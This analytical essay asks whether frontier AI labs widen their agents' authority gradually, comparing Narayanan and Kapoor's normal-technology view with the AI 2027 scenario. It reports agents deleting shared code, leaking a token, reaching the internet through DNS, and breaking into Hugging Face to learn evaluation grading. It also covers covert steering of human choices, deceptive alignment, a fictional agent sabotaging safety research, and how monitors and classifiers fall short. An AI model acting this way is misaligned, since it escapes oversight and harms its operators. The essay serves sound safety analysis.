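# Do Frontier AI Labs Hand Authority to Their Own AI Agents Gradually?

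## What it means for a lab to hand authority to its own AI agents

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. These companies sell access to their models and also use them in their own work, much of which now goes to agents. An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. When a program fails, a chatbot can explain why, while an agent can open the program's files, change them, run the result, read the error message and try again. Anthropic's coding agent is Claude Code and OpenAI's is Codex. Each company sells its agent to the public, and its own staff use it too.

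Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI system inside its own company, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, argues that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, partly because a lab gains so much by automating the work of its own researchers, its scarcest labor. The report's definition covers only systems that nobody outside the company can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) considers that too narrow, since a lab can sell a model and also use it to work on the code that trains the next one. It would count any model that does research, generates training data, runs evaluations or maintains core infrastructure for its developer. Much of the public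 evidence about labs' agents concerns products that labs both sell and use internally, especially Claude Code.

Once a model is public, any customer can misuse it or report what goes wrong. A system that stays inside the company can cause harm only through what its developer lets it do, on purpose or by mistake, and outsiders have little way of knowing what that is. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that users, researchers, journalists and competitors generate information about released products, while information about internal ones comes from the company itself.

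### The four parts of authority

An agent's authority consists of what it can access, what it may do without approval, how long it may run, and who checks the result. Delegation means giving an agent authority over work that a person would otherwise do or approve.

Reach covers the files, machines, accounts and networks that an agent's actions can touch. According to Kwon and Casper, labs can let internal systems read the company's private code, write to experimental code, launch training runs and call on other internal AI systems, none of which an outside customer's chatbot could do. Agents can cause accidents with ordinary access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from the company's internal incident log: an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code, another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and another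 attempted changes to a live database. Anthropic attributes all of these to overeagerness. Reach also includes unintended routes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident at OpenAI in which an agent used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to contact an outside chatbot.

Approval is the part that users of coding agents see most often. A permission prompt is a request for a person's approval before an agent takes a particular action. In Claude Code's manual mode, prompts appear before most file edits, system commands and network connections. In auto mode, an AI classifier checks actions before they run, in place of a person. In bypass mode, the agent acts without permission prompts. *Permission modes*, a page in Anthropic's product documentation, distinguishes these settings from sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit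 what an action can affect once it runs. Any of the modes can be combined with a sandbox. Anthropic advises people to use bypass mode only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage, which lets the agent act more freely but limits what it can affect.

Running time matters because an agent keeps working while people decide what to do about it. Charnock and colleagues want labs to disclose whether their internal models typically run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. In the OpenAI incident, an automated monitor flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

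A colleague, a set of automated tests, or another AI system may check the code an agent changes, or it may go unchecked. Checks also differ in what they look for. According to figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50 of them. These figures cover safety reviews and don't show how many engineers read an agent's code for ordinary bugs, since a lab could be thorough at one kind of review and careless at the other.

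Researchers often reduce all this to a single scale of autonomy. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), such scales go back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) uses five levels, named for the human's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs every action, an approver hears from the agent only when it fails or reaches a risky step, and an observer can only watch. The scale describes human approval well, but it is much less informative about what the agent can access. Someone who merely observes an agent inside a sealed container has arguably handed over less authority than an approver whose agent has full access to the company's computing cluster.

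### One repair at three levels of authority

Suppose a lab is training a model using a training pipeline, a chain of programs that prepares text, feeds it to the model and saves the model's progress. The pipeline restarts after every hardware failure, and each time it skips some of the text. An engineer asks an agent to fix the fault.

At the lowest level of authority, the agent reads the logs and the code, finds the likely cause and suggests a change. The engineer decides whether the diagnosis is right and makes the edit. A bad suggestion wastes some of the engineer's time.

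With more authority, the agent edits a working copy of the code and runs the tests. The engineer reads the changes and accepts or rejects them before any reach the real training run, so a bad edit does damage only if the engineer misses it.

With still more authority, the agent edits the code, launches the job on the cluster and reports afterwards. If the repair was wrong, the model may have trained on the wrong data all night by the time the engineer reads the report. The engineer also relies on the agent's account of events unless somebody checks the logs.

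| | Suggests a change | Edits; a person reviews | Edits, launches, then reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can reach | Code and logs, read-only | A working copy and test machines | The live pipeline and the cluster |
| What it may do without approval | Read and propose | Edit and test | Edit, test and launch |
| How long it may run | Minutes | Until the edit is ready for review | Hours or days |
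| Who checks, and when | The engineer, before any edit | The engineer, before the code goes live | The engineer, after the job has started |

The agent might write exactly the same repair in all three cases, but the point at which a human can stop it differs. A lab could also choose an arrangement between two columns, such as letting the agent launch only small test jobs. Pistillo and colleagues propose that labs report how much computing power their agents may use for experiments at the agents' own discretion.

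The stakes in the right-hand column are real. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs its programs. Claude had also queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. The auto mode classifier, another AI system, flagged the commands before they ran. Claude already had the access to issue them, and the classifier was the only thing in the way.

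### Why usage is a weak measure of authority

Labs publish a good deal about how much they use agents but much less about what the agents may do. Usage figures don't measure authority. In the repair example, the agent writes every line whether a person reviews the edit or the agent launches the job unseen, so a count of AI-written code is the same in both cases. Counts of running agents, or of the hours they work, have the same weakness. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges, but Pistillo and colleagues report that people there and at other labs still set the broad research directions and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. They divide delegation into doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do, and judge that delegation of deciding is the least advanced.

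Usage can also understate delegation. If a lab's agents wrote a tenth of its code and deployed that tenth without human review, the lab would have low usage and high delegation.

More detailed measures come closer to showing how much authority agents have. Anthropic classifies its research work by who does most of it, and reserves the label "AI leads" for tasks that an agent mostly completes from a high-level request. People still supervise those tasks, correct course and approve the output. Pistillo and colleagues add that a company-wide average can hide a single line of research in which agents lead every task. An agent's capability doesn't show how much authority it has either. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", in which its models could handle more autonomy than they exercise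 in practice.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct measure available, an AI permission list. The lab would record what human approval, if any, an agent needs for each kind of action, such as changing production code, starting a training run, deploying a model or opening sensitive data. Labs that use agents must make these decisions anyway, so compiling the list should not be hard. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ from the list. Managers may grant exceptions freely, or people may approve actions without checking them.

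The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, whose 1997 work Pistillo and colleagues cite, distinguished formal authority in human organizations, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who lacks the time or knowledge to examine subordinates' proposals tends to approve them, which gives the subordinates real authority without any change to the organization chart. Something similar can happen with AI agents. In 86% of cases in a trial that Pistillo and colleagues report, people chose the option that their AI agent was covertly assigned to favor. That figure alone doesn't show how often the agent persuaded them, since they might have chosen the same option anyway, but it is a reason to examine how much control people have when they approve an agent's proposals.

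Anthropic and OpenAI both report measures of how AI contributes to their research, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither has proposed a level at which those measures would trigger limits. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic is considering human review for certain decisions as agents take on more of its research, but has not said which ones.

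### Who grants the authority

A lab usually hands over authority through several separate acts. An employee picks a setting, a team develops a habit, and the company writes a policy, and these changes can happen at different speeds.

Claude Code's settings illustrate the layers. A user can switch from approving each action to auto mode with a keystroke, in the middle of a task. A project's settings file can set the starting mode for everyone who works on that project, overriding their personal defaults. But only the user or the organization's administrators can turn on auto mode or bypass mode, and Anthropic lets administrators forbid both.

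Employees may give agents more authority before their company decides to. Gusto, one of Anthropic's business customers, adopted auto mode because its engineers, tired of permission prompts, were drifting toward bypassing the checks. The decision followed what staff were already doing, and arguably restrained it a little. At Garner Health, another customer, the company's decision came first, and it made auto mode the default for all 550 employees at once. Anthropic staged the change for its customers. It announced auto mode as the default for individual and team subscribers from August 14, 2026, but left it optional at first for large enterprises so that their administrators could review it. Auto mode was already the default for Anthropic's own staff.

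Neither customer is a frontier lab, and labs disclose little about how their own teams handle such choices. But the layers complicate any claim about pace. A lab's written policy may stay the same for a year while its engineers approve more of their agents' work and read less of it. By contrast, changing a single default setting can alter within a day what thousands of agents are allowed to do.

### The two claims in dispute

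Labs do not deny that they are delegating to AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company is handing them a growing share of AI development. The disagreement is about the terms on which labs delegate, and it involves two claims that are easy to confuse.

One claim is that labs widen an agent's authority gradually, as the agent proves reliable. One would expect this on the normal-technology view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that AI spreads, and that people control it, much as with earlier general-purpose technologies. Gradual steps alone don't support the claim, because a lab might widen authority a little each month only because a rival had done so or because its reviewers had fallen behind. Pistillo and colleagues also describe labs handing over work gradually, but they expect competition to continue the process until no human remains involved.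 Evidence for the claim therefore has to show that labs widen authority over a kind of task after the agent has built a good record on it, and refuse to do so where the record is poor. Under the fast-delegation case, labs would give their own agents broad authority sooner than ordinary adoption would suggest, and before the agents' records justified it.

The other claim is that a lab can withdraw authority when an agent fails. Changing the software setting is simple. When a Claude Code administrator disables auto mode, even running sessions leave it once the setting reaches them. It may be harder for people to take over the work again. If agents have spent six months rewriting the training pipeline and launching their own jobs, going back to human review requires enough engineers who still understand the pipeline to read everything the agents produce. A lab could widen authority slowly, with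 good evidence at each step, and still lack those engineers when it wants to reverse course.

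## The case that labs will widen authority slowly

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor set out the normal-technology view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call a technology normal when people and institutions control how it spreads and what it does, which makes its spread gradual. Their examples include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. The essay presents the view as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation. If a lab let its agents act without restriction across the company tomorrow, that would weaken the prediction but not the recommendation.

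### The robot sent for paperclips

Narayanan and Kapoor make their argument about authority in reply to a well-known thought experiment, the paperclip maximizer. In it, an AI system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible takes that goal literally and seizes the world's resources to reach it. They object that an organization will want to see a system perform reliably where less is at stake before letting it make consequential decisions, and that a system without common sense would fail at that earlier stage.

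Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it rather than give it a more important job. They call this sequence "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology".

The same sequence could happen with the faulty training pipeline in the previous section. An agent told to make a failing test pass could delete the test. The engineer reviewing the edit would notice, and the team would not let that agent launch jobs on the cluster. If a better agent later made sound repairs for some months, the team would let it launch small test jobs, and then larger ones.

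This argument rules out granting authority without a record to support it, but that record could take two weeks or ten years to build. The reasons to expect a slow process are in other parts of the essay.

### Why more authority may not pay

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI mainly because of market forces, with support from regulation. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

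A company that watches its costs would widen an agent's authority in steps, because errors cost more in some tasks than in others. Suppose that each time an agent acts alone, it saves $100 of an engineer's time. If a bad code edit costs $200 to undo, the company saves money as long as the agent fails less than half the time. If a bad launch of a training run wastes $50,000 of computing, the agent has to fail less than once in 500 launches. The same agent can be reliable enough to edit code and still be far from reliable enough to launch a training run. This calculation assumes that whoever grants the authority also pays for the errors.

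Narayanan and Kapoor's other reason is legibility, or how well people can see what a system did and why. Work stays legible when a person specifies each stage of a job and checks it before the next begins. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these stages are inefficient and that companies will always be tempted to remove them and let an AI system do the whole task. But they expect the resulting risks to act as a natural check on that temptation.

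This seems weaker than the point about errors. A wasted training run shows up on a bill, but an engineer who stops reading an agent's edits saves time today and faces the consequences only when something breaks that nobody understands. Narayanan has since described the temptation in stronger terms. He warned in a keynote to a machine-learning conference, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that AI companies want people to use agents as black boxes, and that doing so leads people to give up control gradually. He recommends resisting, and mastering a task before using AI for it, but if the check depends on that much self-discipline, it isn't very natural.

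The keynote also gives figures on reliability, which Narayanan's team separates from capability. The team grouped ten to twelve measures under four headings: whether an agent performs the same way each time, whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings, whether it can tell afterwards if it succeeded, and whether people can recover from its failures. Consistency shows why accuracy isn't enough. An agent that scores 70% might always succeed on seven kinds of task in ten, so a company can hand it those seven. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing on any task, which makes it close to useless without supervision. None of the agent benchmarks the team examined distinguished these two cases. Across about two years of models from three frontier labs, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent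 Reliability* (2026) announces a paper, with Kapoor and Narayanan among the coauthors, that urges developers to measure reliability separately from capability for this reason.

Narayanan's rule of thumb, based on these results, is that an agent can for now have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and running without people. A coding agent that launches training jobs by itself has all three. Labs have at least tried this, as in the Anthropic session described earlier, when a classifier flagged Claude's commands to the cluster. One could read that session as a near miss that supports the rule, or as evidence that a lab will try the combination anyway and use a second AI system as a safeguard.

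### Electric motors and self-driving cars

The essay draws on two histories to predict slow change, starting with the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove its machines through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric source of power, left everything else alone and gained little. The large gains came after they realized that electricity could deliver power wherever a machine needed it, and rearranged the building around the production line. They also had to change how they trained, hired and organized workers. According to an analysis by Paul A. David that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, the electric dynamo barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station.

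Self-driving cars, the more recent case, developed in a loop. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, ran a similar loop in a few hours, but cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could scale up from one round to the next.

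These histories support different conclusions, and only the one about cars has much to do with authority. Factory owners saw little benefit from electric motors at first because their buildings suited steam, not because they limited the motors' use until they trusted them. Electrification is therefore a reason to expect AI's economic benefits to arrive late, but a company could still give agents sweeping authority in the first year and gain little from it.

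Self-driving cars fit the argument from demonstrated reliability, since developers moved them to harder conditions as they improved. But developers had to move slowly, because a crash can kill a stranger and no company can stage a million real crossings overnight. A coding agent in a sandbox falls somewhere between the car and the chess program, because its tests run in minutes and an engineer can throw away a bad edit. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of what slows the loop, authority over that kind of work could widen within months and still rest on a good record. Launching a large training run is more like driving on a public road, because mistakes are expensive and there are few chances to practice.

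### Claims about the economy and claims about one organization

The claim that diffusion takes decades is about a whole economy, in which thousands of firms, professions and regulators have to adjust. Much of the confusion about what this view predicts for AI labs comes from mixing up that claim with claims about a single firm. Narayanan's slide presentation in *AI as Normal Technology* lists learning curves, safety, organizational change, and laws and norms as things that slow diffusion. All of these can slow an economy while one firm in it changes its practice in a week.

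Narayanan made the limit explicit in a 2025 conversation with O'Reilly, the technology publisher. He said the pace of adoption depends on how fast people change their behavior and organizations find new business models, and added, "And I don't mean the AI companies." He meant all the other companies that will deploy AI. So the figure of several decades is a forecast about those companies, not about Anthropic or OpenAI. The adoption statistics that go with it are also a poor guide to a company whose staff build the tools. In August 2024, for example, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

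The argument from demonstrated reliability applies to how any single organization adopts technology, including those that make it. The points about damaging errors and lost legibility apply just as broadly. These are the claims that a lab's conduct can support or refute.

The best-known reply to the essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, also disputes this part. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative adopters, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. The essay surveyed about 50 uses of predictive software in consequential decisions, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT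 for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer an American Medical Association survey, in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

The surveys evidently counted different things, and a doctor who asks for a second opinion still makes the decision. But the AI Futures Project's point about the route still holds despite the dispute over numbers. The robot story assumes an owner who watches the robot and decides whether to promote it. When individual employees pick up a general-purpose tool on their own, as Gusto's engineers did when they drifted toward skipping permission prompts, no one plays that role until the company catches up.

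### Between approving every action and trusting the model

A lab can widen an agent's authority gradually without having a person approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor treat constant approval as one extreme and leaving safety decisions to a well-trained model as the other. They expect constant approval to fail in most settings because it uses up most of the time that automation saves, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a competitor with looser controls wins. They have more confidence in the controls between these extremes, many of which engineers already use on other systems.

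| Control | How it works | In the training-pipeline example |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | People assess the system before deployment and at intervals afterwards | A team examines a month of the agent's repairs before letting it launch jobs |
| Monitoring | Software watches the system as it runs and calls a person when behavior departs from what they expect | An alert goes out when the agent touches files unrelated to the fault |
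| Least privilege | The system gets only the access its task requires | The agent can restart this pipeline and no other |
| Reversible actions | Designers make sure that people can undo changes | The cluster keeps earlier copies of the model's progress |
| Circuit breakers | Operations stop automatically past a set limit | The job halts if it uses more than a fixed amount of computing |

The essay also mentions formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that code meets its specification, and having a simpler, more dependable AI system oversee a more capable one. Claude Code's auto mode is close to the second idea.

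A fall in permission prompts is therefore no evidence against the normal-technology view. A lab could drop every prompt and still be doing what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, if it had tight access limits and good monitoring. But every lab has some monitoring and some access limits, so almost any conduct could pass as a middle way. Telling the cases apart requires knowing whether the lab had the controls in place before it widened its agents' authority, and whether those controls stopped anything.

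### Four premises

The argument from demonstrated reliability can be broken into four premises:

1. An agent's failures appear first in low-stakes work.
2. Somebody notices them.
3. The organization responds by withholding authority.
4. An agent's conduct when little is at stake predicts its conduct when much is.

If all four conditions hold, agents with broad authority will mostly deserve it, but if any one fails, an agent can gain authority it hasn't earned while the lab believes it is being careful.

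There is decent evidence that failures show up early. The first version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, and Google's Gemini image generator produced embarrassing pictures of historical figures. Neither product controlled anything important. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, a September 2026 essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, finds the same pattern in the year's more serious incidents. The agents that broke out of their restrictions were still far from able to cause serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. Kapoor and Narayanan's continuity hypothesis is that dangerous behavior becomes visible in weak forms before it appears in strong ones.

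But people have to judge in advance which work is low-stakes, and they can be wrong. The robot on its errand could kill somebody on its first trip to the store if it ignores traffic laws. Even an evaluation, which is supposed to be the safest place to watch an AI system fail, can be high-stakes if the system isn't well contained. In the largest incident of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking an evaluation got access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside AI company, to find out how the evaluation would grade them.

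A short record can also miss rare failures. An agent that does something disastrous once in every 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of getting through its first 1,000 without a disaster. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, a lab needs roughly 30,000 tasks in a row without a disaster. Labs run enough agents to collect records that long, but the calculation only works if the lab would have known about a failure when it happened.

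The evidence from 2026 looks worst for the argument on this point. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior by their models in late September, and that the problem was far more complex than the public knew. If labs have to search past activity on that scale, many failures did not count against the agents when they occurred. As the previous section noted, people read only a tiny fraction of even the transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI systems can do. An agent may therefore have a clean record only because nobody checked its work. The continuity hypothesis offers some reassurance, because agents that hide their traces badly are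 easier to catch, but this helps only as long as they remain bad at it.

Organizations react to failures they know about. Verma describes labs moving quickly to tighten controls after the summer's incidents, and Parekh reports that OpenAI paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July. Outside the labs, according to Narayanan's keynote, many companies that rushed to automate business processes with agents have begun to recognize the limits, costs and legal liabilities, for instance after an agent deletes production data.

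These cases support the idea that failure has consequences, but not the order of events in the robot story, where the system fails in minor work and never receives the important job. The companies with deleted data had already given their agents access to it. And pausing the training of a new model is different from narrowing what existing agents may do inside the company. Kapoor and Narayanan concede part of this in their September essay, where they write that they had been too confident that companies would take basic control precautions. They also agree with security practitioners that OpenAI's protections were inadequate, although known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This is a clear admission, because the original argument treats precaution as routine for organizations.

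The last premise, that conduct in minor matters predicts conduct in major ones, would not hold for a deceptive system. Researchers use the term "deceptive alignment" for when a system behaves as its developers intend during evaluation and early use, then acts harmfully once it has enough power. Such a system would pass every low-stakes trial, and each success would bring it closer to a position in which it could do damage. The robot story works because the robot is clumsy. A more capable robot would pay for the paperclips if it understood that good conduct would earn it more authority.

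Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They regard it as an important engineering problem for developers to work on before and throughout deployment. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives several grounds for optimism. Safety evaluations already look for deception. Advances in AI help people detect deception as well as help systems carry it out. Defenders can examine a model's internal workings, which nobody can do with a dishonest employee. And if a deceptive system gets past one defense, it still faces others, such as the ordinary financial and security controls around important decisions.

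The reply is reasonable, but it makes a larger concession than it seems to. If deception is possible, a lab can't trust an agent in large matters just because it behaved well in small ones. The lab also needs evidence that the good behavior is genuine. The argument then depends less on the agent's record than on the lab's tools for detecting deception, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that the value of examining a model's internals depends on how much developers invest in the methods. An organization that widened authority strictly according to performance, as the robot's owners do, would have no protection against a deceptive agent.

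The premise can also fail without any deception, because a system with a good record can still fail at a consequential job. Epic, a health-records company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own validation. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis, so in validation the tool could flag cases that physicians had already spotted. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to explain why hospitals adopt AI slowly.

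### The exceptions the authors allow

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their optimism about accidents might not hold if competition made deploying AI so rewarding that companies skipped the usual precautions. They regard such races as an old problem that industry-specific regulation can handle.

Market discipline may also fail when a company is very large. A firm that is careless with a dangerous technology normally loses money and eventually closes, but a large one could do enormous damage first. A hypothetical example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss. One reply is that so much concentrated power would be a bigger problem than the accident. A frontier lab is closer than most companies to being able to cause harm on this scale, because an agent that corrupts a model in training could affect everyone who later uses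 it, and some labs' products have hundreds of millions of users.

The remaining possibility is that a fairly obscure deployer loses control of an agent that then copies itself and spreads. The essay classes this as misalignment, which it describes as the most speculative risk it discusses, and relies on defenses outside the AI system to deal with it. It leaves out military AI because of its secrecy and unusual dynamics.

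The argument from demonstrated reliability also doesn't cover misuse, because it applies only to organizations that have something to lose. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson from the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption.

### How the view has changed since 2025

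In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that advances in capability affect society only through products, adoption and institutional change, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. In their view, institutions therefore have many chances to intervene, and the speed of development is less of a worry. They held that this would remain true even if AI systems improved themselves, but granted in a footnote that such self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong.

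The distinction between development and deployment is hard to apply to labs' own agents. When Anthropic uses Claude to write the code that trains the next Claude, it is developing one AI system by deploying another. An agent with access to the training cluster can do harm before any product reaches a customer and before any of the later stages begin. A year after their original essay, following the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that it had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation.

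The 2025 restatement also separates two sets of arguments, and a reader can accept either set and doubt the other. The first is that better AI won't by itself remove the economic barriers to adoption. The second is that people can keep AI systems safe by controlling them, without first solving alignment, the problem of making a system's aims match its developer's. The safety arguments are the ones that matter for what labs let their agents do, and they have changed the most. In September 2025 the authors thought that control without alignment didn't seem particularly hard and needed no scientific breakthroughs. By September 2026 they described the control of AI agents as an unsolved problem that would require more research, usable tools and changes in how companies organize themselves. They also wanted AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. In the first essay they expected organizations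 to adopt controls largely because doing so was profitable, but in the later one they look for ways to make sure that organizations adopt them.

The most recent statement of this case is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announced a nonprofit research organization in November. It places views of AI on two axes: how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between capability and effect. It observes that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics take only the potential seriously, while others take only the bottlenecks seriously and treat existing institutions as fixed. Kapoor and his coauthors want to take both seriously. They consider AI transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but hold that the pace of transformation will depend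 more on human and organizational change than on capability. They treat alignment as one defense among many and think society's ability to absorb shocks deserves much more attention.

The bottleneck claim is again about society at large and doesn't predict how fast one lab will loosen its controls. Another part of the November position is more relevant to labs. The group behind it sees a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When the group had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers without hesitation. The group plans to repeat the exercise as models improve. If labs grant authority according to reliability, agents should get long, unsupervised runs on work that software tests can grade, while people keep deciding which experiments are worth the computing time.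 Pistillo and colleagues reported roughly this division of labor at Anthropic and other labs.

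## The case that labs will move faster than other firms

Most of the evidence for slow adoption comes from hospitals, factories and other organizations that buy their technology. Frontier labs build their own agents. People who expect fast delegation think this difference is large enough that labs will give their agents broad internal authority while most other companies are still running trials.

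In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, written by the blogger Scott Alexander, the AI Futures Project says the adopters that matter most to its forecast are the labs themselves, the government and the military. It accepts that factories will take longer, but its forecast doesn't depend on the whole economy moving quickly. It argues that the case for slow diffusion is much weaker inside a lab, because regulation is light, the staff are unusually good at using AI, and "no particular obstacle" keeps them from using the newest model.

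That argument is about the use of AI. The reply cites reporting on Anthropic's use of its own models and a remark by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman about AI speeding up AI research. Neither shows what the labs let their models do without approval.

Heavy use of agents leads to broad authority only if something else prompts a lab to grant it. Familiarity could do this, since people who work with an agent every day get used to its output and may check less of it. Automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human direction, gives a lab a reason to drop human approval once approval becomes the slowest step. Competition gives it another reason, because a rival that delegates sooner may pull ahead.

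According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. That system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision, so the goal includes a transfer of authority.

### The company in *AI 2027*

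*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the most detailed account of where this could lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland helped write it. It follows a fictional lab, OpenBrain, month by month as the lab concentrates on agents that speed up its own research. From January 2027, OpenBrain keeps its best model in-house, citing the dangers of release, though it also wants the model for its own work.

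| Date in the story | What the agents do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding, and work on algorithms goes 50% faster than it would without AI | Split the work into small pieces and manage the agent closely |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the top experts at research engineering | Each researcher manages a team of agents |
| June 2027 | 250,000 copies of Agent-3 write, test and submit code on their own | Give high-level feedback and try to keep up with the results |
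| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | Barely follow the work, much as a board of directors follows a company's |

The agents gain this authority by being useful. OpenBrain's staff are at first skeptical of deferring to Agent-3 on strategy, but become less so as it builds a strong record on short-term decisions. This resembles the argument from demonstrated reliability, but it leads to an outcome Narayanan and Kapoor would not want. People can soon see whether a short-term decision turned out well, but not whether a decision about what kind of model to build next did, and Agent-3 tends to tell people what they want to hear.

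Checking also gets harder, because people need several days to double-check one day of Agent-3's work, so OpenBrain uses the weaker Agent-2 to help monitor it. The company generally takes the view that its safety methods seem to work well enough and puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees, whereas in Narayanan and Kapoor's story about the paperclip robot, that burden was on the robot.

Later, people inside the company find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. With a Chinese rival only months behind, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. The story then splits into two endings, and in one, OpenBrain carries on. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he and his coauthors also tried to write an ending in which a long slowdown gave people enough time to fix the problem, but they couldn't make the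 geopolitics realistic.

A story can show how one event might lead to another, but it isn't evidence that those events will happen. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander, who rewrote the story to make it more engaging, suggested that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, faster than about four in five of the futures he would expect.

### What its authors say now

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have since moved in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. Lifland told AXRP that by early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks had slipped from 2028 to around 2030.

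The forecast dates then started to move earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A lab has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By August, the group preferred to forecast this milestone from how much AI already speeds up engineers at AI companies (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

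The largest change came in November. METR, which evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this would put the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of the story. Unless somebody deliberately slows progress, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a lab would choose its AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the low end the story would probably still be ahead of reality.

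These milestones measure how valuable AI systems are to a lab, not how much authority the systems have. But faster progress does affect authority, because it shortens the time a lab spends with each model.

### A record that keeps starting over

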